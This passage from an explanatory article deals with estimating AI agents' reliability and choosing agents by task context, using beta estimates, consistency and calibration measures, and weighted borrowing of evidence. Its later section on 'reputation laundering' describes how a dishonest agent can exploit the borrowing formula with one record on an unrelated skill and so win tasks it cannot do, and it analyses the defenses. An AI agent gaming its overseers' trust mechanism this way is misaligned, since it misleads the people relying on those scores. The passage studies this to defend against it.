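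Statisticians call this an interaction, and a useful measure of the scaffold's importance has to include it. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a framework for testing agents on medical tasks, splits the variation in scores into the model's effect, the scaffold's effect, their interaction and the variation across repeated runs. It measures the scaffold's importance by adding the scaffold's own effect to the interaction and dividing by the total variation. In the example above, with no variation between runs, the scaffold's own share is 0% but this combined share is 100%.

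Gains and losses can also cancel out between kinds of task. An operator could switch agent A to a new scaffold that makes it better at contracts and worse at spreadsheets, while its total stays at 80 in 100. The pooled estimate would still be accurate, but the program's separate records for contracts and spreadsheets would be out of date.

Scaffolds can also interfere with grading. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two of the scaffolds gave agents a different version of a supporting program from the one the grader used. In 13 trials, the agent rebuilt a component with that version, and the grader then crashed.

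### Differences between tasks and between runs

An agent's failures can be concentrated on certain tasks or spread over all of them. For example, two agents could each succeed half the time, one by always solving the same half of the tasks and failing the rest, and the other by having an even chance on every task.

| | Always solves the same half | Flips a coin on each task |
|---|---|---|
| Beta estimate after 50 successes in 100 tasks | 0.50 | 0.50 |
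| Chance that four runs of a random task all succeed | 50% | 6% |
| Chance that at least one of the four succeeds | 50% | 94% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0 |

The second row is pass^k, with k = 4. If p is the agent's success rate on one task, then k independent runs all succeed with probability p^k, and pass^k is the average of p^k over the tasks. The third row, pass@k, is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k. Retrying doesn't help the first agent but helps the second a lot, provided that someone can recognize a correct result. Consistency, the measure that Rabanser and colleagues use, is the average of (2p − 1)². It is 1 for a task that the agent always solves or always fails, and 0 for a task that it solves half the time.

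Only the first agent's results can be predicted from context. If its successes are all on spreadsheets and its failures all on contracts, a program that knows the type of task can forecast every outcome. No information about the task would improve a forecast of 0.5 for the second agent. Most agents are somewhere between these extremes, and a standard formula shows where. With a for the average of p over all tasks, the variance of a single outcome is

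a(1 − a) = (variance of p between tasks) + (average of p(1 − p) within tasks).

For both imagined agents, the total variance in outcomes, a(1 − a), is 0.25. All of it is between tasks for the first agent and within tasks for the second. Information about the task can reduce the mean squared error of a forecast by at most the variance between tasks.

The Princeton results allow a rough estimate of both parts for real agents, after a correction for the small number of runs. The consistency score uses the observed share of successes in five runs of a task, which can differ from the agent's true chance of success, p. An agent with p = 0.5 will often succeed four or five times out of five by luck, so its expected score is 0.2 rather than 0. In general, the expected score from five runs is 1 − 3.2 × the average of p(1 − p), so the variance within tasks is (1 − score) / 3.2.

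One agent in the tracker completed 79.0% of tasks with a consistency of 0.87. Its variance within tasks was about 0.13 / 3.2 = 0.04, or about a quarter of its total variance of 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.17. At the other extreme, an agent that completed 50.3% of tasks with a consistency of 0.55 had 56% of its variance within tasks. The median for the 15 agents was about 41%. Differences between tasks made up more than half of the variance for 14 of the 15 agents. These estimates use rounded scores from two benchmarks combined and assume that the tracker weights the benchmarks equally for both completion and consistency.

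Consistency scores are easy to misread without the success rate. The weakest agent in the tracker completed 16.7% of tasks but had the fifth-highest consistency, 0.80, because an agent that nearly always fails is bound to be consistent. Its total variance was rather small, but 45% of it was within tasks, which is slightly worse than usual.

The scores in an earlier preprint of the study are also unreliable because the formula was wrong. It gave 0 to every task on which the five runs didn't all agree, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one whose results had no pattern. The corrected formula gives 0.36 for four successes in five and 0.04 for three.

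Much of the variation between runs remains even when developers try to remove it. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero wherever the model allowed it. Results still differed, which they attribute to causes such as rounding in the hardware's arithmetic and changes in server load. They warn that agents may be less reliable at the higher temperatures that sometimes give the best success rates. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less consistent. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so the approach they try varies more.

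A program can predict at most the share of variance that lies between tasks, and a type label such as "contract" will usually predict much less, because two contracts can differ greatly in difficulty. Some of what makes a task hard for one agent may also be specific to that agent. The 32% that *SWE-Bench Pro V2* attributes to the task covers only the difficulty shared by all nine combinations of model and scaffold. Some of the remaining variance comes from tasks that suit one combination better than another, and some comes from differences between runs. Separating those two would require running each combination on the same task several times.

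### The agent's own confidence

If some tasks are predictably harder for an agent, the agent might be able to identify them. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after each task and compared the ratings with the results in two ways.

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its observed success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate. Scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.93 and have improved noticeably in recent models.

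The second concerns discrimination, which is how well the ratings separate successes from failures. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so ratings unrelated to the outcome would score about 0.5. The 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75. Discrimination has generally improved in recent models on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones.

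An agent can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination. One that succeeds 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ratings don't help identify the failures. The most accurate agent in the tracker came fairly close to this. It completed 80.0% of tasks and had a calibration score of 0.80, but its discrimination score was only 0.54. Checking the fifth of its results with the lowest confidence would be little better than checking a random fifth.

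Grading errors affect these scores. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, calibration improved more than any other measure. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

Because the agents gave their ratings after finishing, a program could use the ratings to decide which results to check or which tasks to run again, but not which agent should get the task.

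## Keeping separate counts for each context

A program that can identify the kind of task before delegating it can keep a separate beta estimate for each kind. In the earlier example, agent A handled 48 of 50 spreadsheets and 32 of 50 contracts correctly. Separate counts give estimates of 49/52, or 0.94, for spreadsheets (95% interval 0.87 to 0.99) and 33/52, or 0.63, for contracts (95% interval 0.50 to 0.76). The formula is the same as before, but each estimate uses only the records for its own kind of task. A cell is one agent in one context, together with the agent's records in that context.

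### An early version from file sharing

Wang and Vassileva (2003), in *Bayesian Network-Based Trust Model*, proposed something similar for networks in which people download files from one another's computers. A provider may have excellent music files and poor films, so an agent looking for music needs to know how good the provider is at music. For each provider it has used, the agent keeps a Bayesian network, which is a set of linked probability tables. The main variable is whether a download was satisfying. Linked to it are the type of file (five values), the download speed (three) and the file quality (three). Each table lists how common each value was among the satisfying downloads and among the unsatisfying ones, and Bayes' rule turns this around:

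P(satisfying | music) = P(music | satisfying) × P(satisfying) / P(music).

If 70 of 100 downloads were satisfying, 27 of those 70 were music, and 30 of the 100 were music, the estimated probability that a music download will be satisfying is (27/70 × 0.70) / 0.30 = 0.90. This equals 27/30, the success rate in the music cell, so with only one aspect the network gives the same result as a separate count.

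The network becomes useful when two aspects matter at once. Suppose the agent from earlier, which handled 90% of contracts and 40% of Spanish documents correctly, has an overall success rate of 70% and now faces its first Spanish contract. The network assumes that document type and language are unrelated among the successes, and also among the failures. The odds of success on a Spanish contract are therefore the odds for contracts times the odds for Spanish, divided by the overall odds: 9 × (2/3) / (7/3) = 2.57, which is a probability of 0.72. The program can make this forecast without any data on Spanish contracts, but only because the assumption rules out any special difficulty with them. The assumption would fail for an agent that reads Spanish well but has never seen Spanish contract law.

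Wang and Vassileva tested the idea in a simulation with 40 agents, 10 providers and 1,000 interactions. When agents exchanged recommendations, those with networks chose slightly better than those with one general score per provider. When they didn't, the agents with the general score were ahead by the end. The researchers suggest this was because agents had too little experience, which seems likely, since if the interactions were spread evenly over the 400 pairs of agent and provider, each network had two or three downloads to learn from.

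Two of the three aspects, download speed and quality, are also problematic as contexts. An agent normally learns them by downloading the file, and in the simulation they determined whether the agent was satisfied. The probability of satisfaction given high quality therefore depends partly on how satisfaction was defined. Only the file type is clearly a context in the sense needed here.

### How quickly the records run out

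Suppose the program distinguishes eight task types, four sets of tools and three styles of prompt. One agent then has 8 × 4 × 3 = 96 cells, so 480 records give an average of five per cell. If a cell has four successes in five records, the posterior is Beta(5, 2) and the estimate is 0.71. The 95% interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.96, so the agent might fail at most of the tasks in that cell or at very few.

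For an interval of about ten points either side at a success rate of 80%, a cell needs roughly

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 61 records,

or about 5,900 for all 96 cells. This covers one agent with one version of its model. Comparing three agents takes three times as many.

Even this assumes that tasks arrive evenly across the cells, and they don't. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) covers 33,549 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) by five coding agents across ten task types, an average of 671 per cell. But OpenAI's Codex has 10,019 pull requests for new features, while Anthropic's Claude Code has 14 for routine maintenance, 8 for build changes and 5 for changes to automated testing and release.

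*Agent Evaluation Reliability* suggests that it is risky to fill cells that have few records with records of the same model in a different scaffold. On a scale where 1 means a perfectly repeatable ranking, the reliability of rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold was at least 0.94 on all nine benchmarks in the paper's main analysis. For rankings of models that were meant to hold with any scaffold, reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84.

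Cells with few records also lead to bad choices between agents. If two agents have true success rates of 60% and 50% in all 96 cells, and each has 480 records, their pooled rates will almost always put them in the right order. With five records per cell, a program that compares them cell by cell and breaks ties at random picks the worse agent about 38% of the time, so it gets nearly 4 fewer successes per hundred tasks than if it always picked the better one. With 60 records per cell, it still picks the worse agent about 13% of the time.

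Wang and Vassileva's network needs much less evidence because it keeps tables for 8 + 4 + 3 = 15 values instead of filling 96 cells. With 480 records, it has an average of 60 for each task type, 120 for each set of tools and 160 for each prompt style. However, it can't represent an unusually good or bad combination, such as a tool that helps only with spreadsheets.

### Testing whether a split changes the choice of agent

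Separate counts can improve a forecast and change which agent gets the task, but they don't always do both. For example, if every agent gets 90% of spreadsheets and 50% of contracts right, separate counts are very useful for deciding which results a person should check, but they don't help in choosing an agent.

Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, propose the Conditional Information Value Test for choosing between agents. The test needs only a log of past results. It compares the average result under three policies: giving every task to the agent with the best overall average, giving each task to the best agent for the skill it requires, and giving each task to whichever agent did best on that task. Nobody could follow the last policy in practice, so it serves as an upper limit.

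A group of agents passes if choosing the best agent for each task beats the best single agent by at least 0.05, choosing the best agent for each skill beats it by at least 0.03, and no one agent wins every skill. Xia and Wang chose these cutoffs to mark differences large enough to matter and don't present them as tests of statistical significance.

They applied the test to published results from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that agents operate by writing code. Fourteen agents had attempted the same 168 tasks. They grouped the tasks by main app into seven skills, including payments, music and phone.

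| Policy | Success rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best single agent | 0.488 | 0.743 |
| Best agent for each skill | 0.542 | 0.784 |
| Best agent for each task | 0.798 | 0.933 |

The best agent varied by skill. For phone tasks it was GPT-4 Turbo in a scaffold called IPFunCall, for payments GPT-4o in a scaffold that plans before it acts, and for music GPT-4o in a third scaffold. Choosing the agent by skill raised the success rate by 5.4 points, about a sixth of the 31-point gap between the best single agent and the upper limit. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

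Xia and Wang also describe each group of agents by three measures. Heterogeneity, H, is the root-mean-square difference between two agents' scores across skills, averaged over all pairs of agents. N is the average number of records per cell. Skill correlation, C, is the average correlation across agents between the scores on two skills, and it is high when agents that do well on one skill also do well on the others.

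H alone doesn't show that agents specialize. If one agent scores 0.9 on two skills and another scores 0.5 on both, H is 0.4 and C is 1, and separate counts don't improve the choice because the first agent is better at both skills. If one agent scores 0.9 and 0.5 and the other scores 0.5 and 0.9, H is still 0.4 but C is −1, and choosing by skill raises the average score from 0.7 to 0.9. Separate counts are therefore most useful for choosing an agent when H is high, C is low and N is large enough to show which agent is better at each skill. In Xia and Wang's simulations, the favorable conditions were sparse records and correlated skills, but the method tested there lets skills share records at reduced weight. A dishonest agent can exploit that sharing.

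### Gains that come from luck

The test has a weakness, at least as Xia and Wang describe it, because it uses the same log to pick the best agents and to score them. On that log, the best agent for a skill can't do worse at that skill than the best overall agent, so the measured gain is never negative, and chance can make it positive even when there is no real gain.

A simple calculation, not Xia and Wang's, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose all 14 agents have a true success rate of 50% on every skill, with 24 records per cell. Choosing by skill then gains nothing. But the observed rate in a cell varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of √(0.25/24), or 0.10, and the highest of 14 such rates averages 0.672. Over all 168 tasks, the standard deviation is only 0.04, and the highest of the 14 overall rates averages 0.566. The test would therefore show an average gain of 0.106 from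 luck alone, about twice the gain measured on AppWorld.

The real effect of luck was probably smaller. An agent that is much weaker than the others will rarely have the highest rate in a cell, so it does little to raise the maximum by chance. The agents also attempted the same tasks, and a task that all of them solve or all of them fail creates no chance differences between them. But if three agents had equal true rates of 50% and the rest were far behind, luck alone would produce a gain of about 0.054, the same as the measured gain. With two such agents, it would produce a gain of about 0.036, which is still above the cutoff.

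The remedy is to choose agents on some tasks and score them on others. The program divides each skill's tasks into two halves, finds the best agent overall and the best per skill on one half, and compares their results on the other. It then swaps the halves and averages the results. For the 14 identical agents, the average gain from choosing per skill is zero. The gain can also be negative, as it should be when cells with few records lead to worse choices. Using only half the log makes the choices worse than using all 24 records would, so it is better to choose on most of the tasks, score on the rest, and rotate which tasks are used for scoring.

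*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) applied this correction to a different choice, the number of answers a small model should generate for each science question before taking a majority vote. Picking the best number for each question seemed to add 14 points of accuracy for one model and 17 for another. Choosing the number using half of the answers and scoring it on the other half lowered this best-case accuracy by 2.2 and 2.6 points, though with slightly fewer numbers to choose from.

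Xia and Wang also ran their test on three difficulty levels within the 168 tasks and on a separate, harder set of 380 tasks. This table uses the average score rather than the success rate:

| Tasks | H | N | C | Gain from choosing by skill | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 168 | 0.22 | 24.0 | 0.79 | 0.041 | Yes |
| Difficulty 1 | 0.28 | 11.4 | 0.56 | 0.063 | Yes |
| Difficulty 2 | 0.29 | 12.0 | 0.62 | 0.089 | Yes |
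| Difficulty 3 | 0.22 | 9.0 | 0.68 | 0.059 | Yes |
| Harder set | 0.24 | 47.5 | 0.82 | 0.010 | No |

Xia and Wang conclude that skill correlation (C) determines the gain, since the gain is smallest where C is highest. But the number of records per cell (N) could explain much of the same pattern. The three groups with 9 to 12 records per cell have the largest gains, and the one with 47.5 has the smallest, as would be expected if the gains were due to luck. Noise in small cells also lowers the measured correlation between skills, so C would fall as N falls even if the agents were no more specialized. Drawing random sets of about 50 tasks from the 168, ignoring difficulty, could separate the two explanations. If the gain also rose to between 0.06 and 0.09 in those sets, the small number of records would be the cause.

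The upper limit is even more sensitive to luck, because it picks the best of 14 results on each task. Fourteen agents that each succeed at random half the time would together solve almost every task. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) therefore distinguishes this hindsight value from the best success rate achievable by choosing one model before seeing any answers. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) estimated the latter rate from 30 runs of each of three models on each problem. The best single model solved 96.1% of problems, and choosing the model most likely to solve each problem gave 97.4%. With only one run per model, the hindsight value would have been anywhere from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on which run was used.

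Luck explains only part of this advantage, though. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models ten times on each task in 16 benchmarks and corrected for this bias, which decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. For L equally good models with G runs each, they approximate the bias as σ√(2 ln L / G), where σ is the standard deviation of a single run. The correction lowered the upper limit from 53.6% to 49.1% on one programming benchmark, but only from 89.4% to 88.8% on average. The best single model on each benchmark averaged 82.4%, so most of the advantage remained.

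*The Routing Plateau* (2026) similarly found that the upper limit for nine models hardly changed when the majority result of ten answers replaced a single answer. That limit was 82.7%, but the best method for choosing a model in advance reached only 68.4%. Models do differ on individual tasks, but a program needs some visible property of the task to make use of those differences.

### Results for newer agents

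More recent data suggest that choosing an agent by task type usually gains little. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared combinations of open models and prompt styles on four benchmarks. Using the best combination for each benchmark scored 0.796, while the best single combination scored 0.776. The 0.020 gain would not pass Xia and Wang's test, even before correcting for luck.

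*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger matrix, with eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each run in two scaffolds on 54 benchmarks. Models that were better on one benchmark were usually better on the others, and a single factor accounted for 67% of the variation in the 16 agents' scores. This favors one overall ranking. But the models ranged from the very small GPT-5 nano to the strongest available. If a program were choosing among several strong agents, the shared factor would probably explain less of the variation in their scores, and specialization would explain more.

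In the same results, differences between benchmarks made up about three-quarters of the variance in scores that remained after accounting for the model and the scaffold. An agent's overall average is therefore a poor forecast of its score on any one benchmark, even when the averages rank the agents correctly.

In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) analyzed 7,156 pull requests that five coding agents submitted to real projects, mostly in 2025. They counted a pull request as accepted if the project merged it. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of success because reviewers may be more lenient about documentation than about new code. Codex had the highest acceptance rate overall (77.9%) and for bug fixes (83.0%). Claude Code had the highest rate for documentation (92.3%) and new features (72.6%), and Cursor had the highest for tests (77.8%).

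Some of these leads rest on very few records. Claude Code's 92.3% for documentation is 12 acceptances out of 13, with a beta interval from 66% to 98%. All five agents were above 79% on that task type. Of 64 comparisons between two agents on one task type, only six were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. In all six, the winner had the higher overall rate, so none is a reason to depart from the overall ranking.

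Splitting the counts by context is still useful for forecasting. The agent Devin had 61.6% of its pull requests accepted overall, but only 45.6% of its bug fixes.

### Choosing the contexts

A context has to be identifiable before the task starts. The task types in the pull-request data don't quite meet this condition, because a language model assigned them to pull requests that the agents had already written. A program would have to classify the request instead. It should also classify its old records by their requests, or the counts will cover a different group of tasks from the one it is forecasting.

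The number of contexts should depend on the number of records. At about 60 records per cell, 480 records are enough for eight cells, so the example can keep separate counts only for its eight task types. The program can often make the other two distinctions unnecessary by writing every request from the same template and always giving the agent the same tools. Rare task types can share an "other" group.

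Contexts also need to differ in outcome, and the program should check this for the agent it intends to use, because averages across agents can hide large differences between them. Across all five coding agents, new features and bug fixes had almost the same acceptance rate, 66.1% and 66.0%, but on bug fixes alone the agents ranged from Devin's 45.6% to Codex's 83.0%. Difficulty also isn't a reliable guide to which contexts to separate when choosing between agents. Shi and colleagues selected 12 of their 54 benchmarks and found that every other benchmark ranked the agents much as one of those 12 did. The 12 included both easy and hard benchmarks.

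With 60 records in each of two contexts and success rates near 80%, a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be chance. A smaller difference may be real, but it is little reason to keep separate counts, especially if the program would delegate the task at either rate. If the program tries many ways of dividing the same records and keeps the one with the largest gap, it will be selecting for luck again. It is safer to choose the contexts using older records and then check that the gap is still there in newer ones.

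## Borrowing evidence from similar contexts

Suppose an agent has completed 18 of 20 spreadsheets correctly but has handled only two contracts, one of them correctly. An estimate from contracts alone would rest on two records, and a pooled success rate would mostly reflect spreadsheets. The program can instead borrow evidence by counting records from one context, at reduced weight, towards the estimate for another. De Finetti's partial exchangeability allows this, because success on one type of task can be some evidence about another. The program must then decide how similar two contexts are and how much weight to give records from a similar context.

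### Measuring similarity

*Representing Context for Multiagent Trust Modeling* (Bradshaw, Rehák and colleagues, 2006) represents each situation as a point in a space whose dimensions are the features that might affect performance. In its simulation, an aid organization hires transport companies after a disaster. Each job has a cargo type, a size and a road quality. Cargo types are scored by how much care they need, with 5 for medical supplies, 1 for food and 0.2 for durable goods. The distance d between two jobs is a weighted sum of the differences between the logarithms of these features. Only ratios matter, so a 30-ton load is as far from a 20-ton load as a 3,000-ton load is from a 2,000-ton load.

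The model stores each company's results at a limited number of points, called reference contexts. After each job, it updates every reference context with weight e^(−d), where d is the distance from the job. To forecast a new job, it averages the stored ratings with weights calculated the same way. If a job is farther than a set distance from every reference context, it becomes a new reference context. Otherwise, the nearest reference context moves slightly towards the job. About 12 reference contexts per company gave slightly better results than a regular grid of 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 points, because real jobs cluster in a small part of the space.

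Bradshaw and colleagues measured the extra cost that unreliable companies caused. Models with reference contexts did much better than models with one general rating per company when reliability depended on the cargo type or on all three features. When reliability didn't depend on the job, the models with a general rating did slightly better because they learned faster.

The results also depended on the distance measure. The better version multiplied each feature's logarithmic difference by 4. For two jobs that differ only in size, this makes the weight e^(−d) equal to the ratio of the smaller size to the larger, raised to the fourth power. A 20-ton job has a weight of (2/3)^4, or 0.20, at a reference context for 30 tons. The worse version used a multiplier of 1 for size and road quality, which raises that weight to 0.67 and blends jobs that should have stayed separate. Both versions gave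 a food delivery a weight of only 0.0016 at an otherwise identical reference context for medical supplies, so the model kept cargo types almost separate and borrowed evidence mainly across sizes and road qualities.

Distances are harder to define for features that aren't numbers. Osman, Sierra and colleagues (2011), in *Trust and Matching Algorithms for Selecting Suitable Agents*, compare tasks by the meaning of the words that describe them, so a good record of selling beer counts more towards selling wine than towards selling fish. They place the words in a hierarchy of concepts and count the steps l on the shortest path between two of them. They also count the depth h of the most specific concept that covers both, since two kinds of dog have more in common than two kinds of object. With the default settings, the similarity is

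e^(−l) × tanh(h),

where tanh(h) rises from 0 towards 1 as h grows. In their example, "boy" and "girl" are four steps apart and "boy" and "teacher" six, and in both cases "person", at depth 2, is the most specific concept that covers both. The similarities are 0.018 and 0.002. These are very low, and their sample algorithm ignores any term with a similarity below 0.8, while even terms one step apart can't exceed 0.37. Anyone using it would have to loosen the default settings before it borrowed much.

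The forecast is the product of two probabilities. One is the agent's ability, which Osman and colleagues set equal to the similarity between the new task and the most similar task the agent has completed. The other is the agent's willingness to do what it promised, and each past record changes this estimate in proportion to the record's similarity to the new task. An agent that has succeeded once in a hundred attempts at the same task therefore gets an ability score close to 1, and its 99 failures lower only its willingness score.

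Their tests simulated a flood in which an emergency agency had to choose among 20 water-level sensors at each of six locations. Choosing by past performance was clearly better than choosing at random, and it found an accurate sensor at every location within about 20 rounds. But every record was about the same task, reading a water level, so the tests don't show whether borrowing evidence from a different kind of task works.

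Systems that choose between language models now usually measure similarity with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Li's *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* (2025) estimates a model's success on a new request by averaging its results on the most similar past requests. This nearest-neighbor method matched and often beat much more complex ones. The method works only if similar requests tend to suit the same models. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) instead sorts requests into clusters and describes each model by its error rate in each cluster. The clusters resemble reference contexts, except that the estimate for a new request uses results from only one cluster. The system can add a newly released model after the model answers a small set of test requests.

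Simple methods of this kind do well in comparisons. Across the five benchmarks in *The Routing Plateau*, choosing a model by nearest neighbors gave an average accuracy of 76.95% and choosing by cluster gave 76.78%, while the best of the 21 methods reached 77.01%. All 21 methods stay far below the hindsight upper limit, which the paper attributes to their mainly learning which models are strong overall. Averaging over similar requests would also reveal which models are strong overall, so these scores are only weak evidence that a model's performance on one request helps much in predicting its performance on similar ones.

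### A formula for borrowing

Xia and Wang combine the records with a single formula that covers pooling, separate counts and everything in between. Let n_j be an agent's number of records on skill j and o_j its observed success rate there. W_kj is the weight of a record on skill j towards the estimate for skill k, and a skill's own records always have weight 1. The estimate for skill k is

Σ W_kj n_j o_j / Σ W_kj n_j,

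with both sums over all skills j. Since n_j × o_j is the number of successes on skill j, this is the weighted number of successes divided by the weighted number of records.

If every weight is 1, the formula gives total successes divided by total records, which is the pooled success rate. If W is the identity matrix, with 1 for a skill's own records and 0 for all others, only n_k o_k / n_k = o_k is left, the success rate on that skill alone. For the agent with 18 of 20 spreadsheets and 1 of 2 contracts, the estimate for contracts changes with the weight of a spreadsheet as follows:

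| Weight of a spreadsheet record | Calculation | Estimate for contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate counts) | 1 / 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | (1 + 1.8) / (2 + 2) | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | (1 + 9) / (2 + 10) | 0.83 |
| 1 (pooled) | (1 + 18) / (2 + 20) | 0.86 |

At a weight of 0.1, the 20 spreadsheets count as much as two contracts. Their influence shrinks as the agent handles more contracts. Agent A succeeded on 48 of 50 spreadsheets and 32 of 50 contracts, so the same weight raises its estimate for contracts only from 0.64 to 0.67.

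Xia and Wang tested the formula in simulations with 12 agents and four skills, running 500 trials per setting. The skills formed two groups, and a record for one skill counted towards another only if both were in the same group. They measured routing regret, the gap between the true success rate of the best agent for a skill and that of the agent the program chose, averaged over the skills. With strongly specialized agents and one record per cell, regret was 0.107 with borrowing and 0.176 with separate counts. The two methods converged as the number of records grew. When the agents had similar skills, pooling was good enough.

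In one series of simulations, regret fell from 0.160 without borrowing to 0.109 at a weight of 0.1, and higher weights added little benefit. This is possibly because, with a single pass or fail per skill, separate counts leave many agents tied at 0 or 1. Any borrowing from one related skill breaks those ties, and every weight between 0 and 1 ranks the agents in the same order: success on both skills, on the target skill only, on the other skill only, and on neither. If so, the result is little help in choosing a weight for a program that has more records or needs an accurate probability.

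Borrowing between unrelated skills raised regret by 0.018 compared with keeping separate counts. Xia and Wang avoided this by estimating the weights from the data. They calculated the correlation between two skills across agents, multiplied it by a chosen strength, such as 0.1, and set the weight to zero if the correlation was negative. When skills were unrelated, the weights shrank towards zero and borrowing no longer raised regret.

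A program with three agents can't do this well, because a correlation calculated from three points is mostly noise. It would need results for many more agents, perhaps from a public benchmark, or another way to judge similarity.

Correlated skills can also differ greatly in difficulty, which causes an error that Xia and Wang's simulations couldn't show because every cell had the same number of records. Suppose two agents have each completed 45 of 50 spreadsheets, but the first has completed 25 of 50 contracts and the second 2 of 5. With spreadsheets weighted at 0.1, the estimate for contracts is 29.5/55, or 0.54, for the first agent and 6.5/10, or 0.65, for the second. The second agent gets the higher estimate, despite completing a smaller share of its contracts, because it has fewer contracts to offset its results on easier work. The program could reduce this error by borrowing only how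 far an agent was above or below the average for spreadsheets. That would give neither agent an advantage here, since both had the same result on spreadsheets.

### Reputation earned on other tasks

The formula has a more serious weakness when an agent has no record at all on the target skill. Suppose it has B records on one other skill, with success rate o and weight β. The estimate for the target skill is then

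(β × B × o) / (β × B) = o.

Both the weight and the number of records cancel, so a single success at taking notes gives the agent a perfect score for making phone calls, whether the weight is 0.5 or 0.001. This can happen to an honest newcomer, and a dishonest agent can cause it deliberately. Xia and Wang call this reputation laundering.

Xia and Wang demonstrated the attack on the AppWorld results by adding an agent with perfect results on note-taking and no ability or record on phone tasks. Among the real agents, scores on these two skills correlated at 0.86, so borrowing between them seemed well justified. At a weight of 0.1, the program sent its phone tasks to the new agent, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94. One note-taking record raised regret as much as 24 did. The attack also worked when the agent returned under a new name with eight records, or divided 24 records among as many as six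 names. Xia and Wang report that it succeeded at weights of 0.05 and above, but the algebra implies that any positive weight would work, so 0.05 was presumably the smallest they tried.

The added agent also distorted the test of whether choosing agents by skill is worthwhile. Its perfect note-taking score gave it a high overall average, which made sending everything to one agent look better than it was. The measured gain from choosing by skill fell from 0.19 to −0.06.

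Most of the obvious defenses failed. Limiting how many note-taking records an agent can collect doesn't help when one record is enough. Capping the borrowed contribution doesn't help because a smaller contribution cancels just as a larger one does. Estimating the weight from the data fails because the two skills are correlated among honest agents. Xia and Wang could identify every attacker by its perfect record on one skill and empty record on the other, but identifying attackers doesn't stop them unless the program acts on that information.

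The defense that worked was a rule against borrowing for any agent with no direct record on the target skill, which brought regret back to 0. But the rule also stops the program from borrowing for an honest agent on its first phone task, when the program has the least other evidence about it. The formula then produces no score, so the program needs a default score or a way to try the agent out.

*AgentReputation* (2026), a proposed reputation system for AI agents, is stricter. In one example, an agent has completed 92% of 500 debugging tasks, and the system ignores all of them when assigning security work. The agent has to build a separate reputation by doing lower-stakes security tasks under expert review. This prevents laundering, but it also discards evidence of poor performance. An agent that had failed most of those 500 debugging tasks would probably be a poor choice for security work,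 but it would have to be tested on security tasks before the system could reflect that.

An agent can get around the no-direct-evidence rule by attempting one phone task and failing it, because the program starts borrowing again once the agent has a direct record. In Xia and Wang's test, an agent with one failed phone task needed 64 perfect note-taking records to win the phone tasks. At a weight of 0.1, its score is 6.4/7.4, or 0.86. Agents with two or more failures didn't win the phone tasks with up to 64 such records, but this makes the rule look stronger than it is. By the formula, two failures and 128 perfect records also give 0.86 (12.8/14.8). The number of records needed grows only in proportion to the number of failures, and note-taking records may take very little effort to produce.

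Reference contexts can have the same problem. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that their model inherently resists agents that build trust on small contracts and exploit it on large ones, because it gives little weight to distant records. In the simplest version of the model, however, the forecast is the weighted sum of the ratings divided by the sum of the weights. If a company has done only small jobs at one reference context, that context's weight cancels and the company's rating carries over in full to a large job. The model resists this exploitation only once the company also has records closer to the large job. Osman and colleagues' method avoids the problem by using similarity as the ability score. If the closest task an agent has completed has a similarity of 0.1, the forecast can't exceed 0.1, however many such tasks the agent has completed.

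### Adding a prior

Xia and Wang's formula has no prior. The beta estimate does, and borrowed records can enter it as fractions of a success or failure:

(1 + weighted successes) / (2 + weighted records).

The calculations below use this version and are not from Xia and Wang's paper. At a weight of 0.1, one perfect record elsewhere gives an estimate of 1.1/2.1, or 0.52, barely above the 0.5 of an agent with no records. With 24 perfect records, the estimate is 3.4/4.4, or 0.77. The estimate depends on the number of records again because the weights no longer cancel.

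A stricter method ranks agents by the lower end of the 95% credible interval, which is low for an agent with little evidence. The table compares an honest agent that has completed 20 of 24 phone tasks and has no other records with three agents that rely on borrowed records.

| Agent's records | Without a prior | With a prior | Lower end of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 perfect record elsewhere | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
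| 24 perfect records elsewhere | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| 64 perfect records elsewhere, 1 failed phone task | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| 20 of 24 phone tasks | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

Adding a prior moves the honest agent from last place to first. Its lead is narrow, but much clearer when the agents are compared by the lower end of the interval. The program can therefore drop the no-direct-evidence rule and give a newcomer some credit for related work without ranking it above an agent with a good direct record.

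A flat prior can also make estimates worse. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-Agent*, worked out when the beta estimate has a lower expected squared error than the raw success rate. For n direct records and a true success rate θ, the condition is

θ(1 − θ) ≥ n / (8n + 4).

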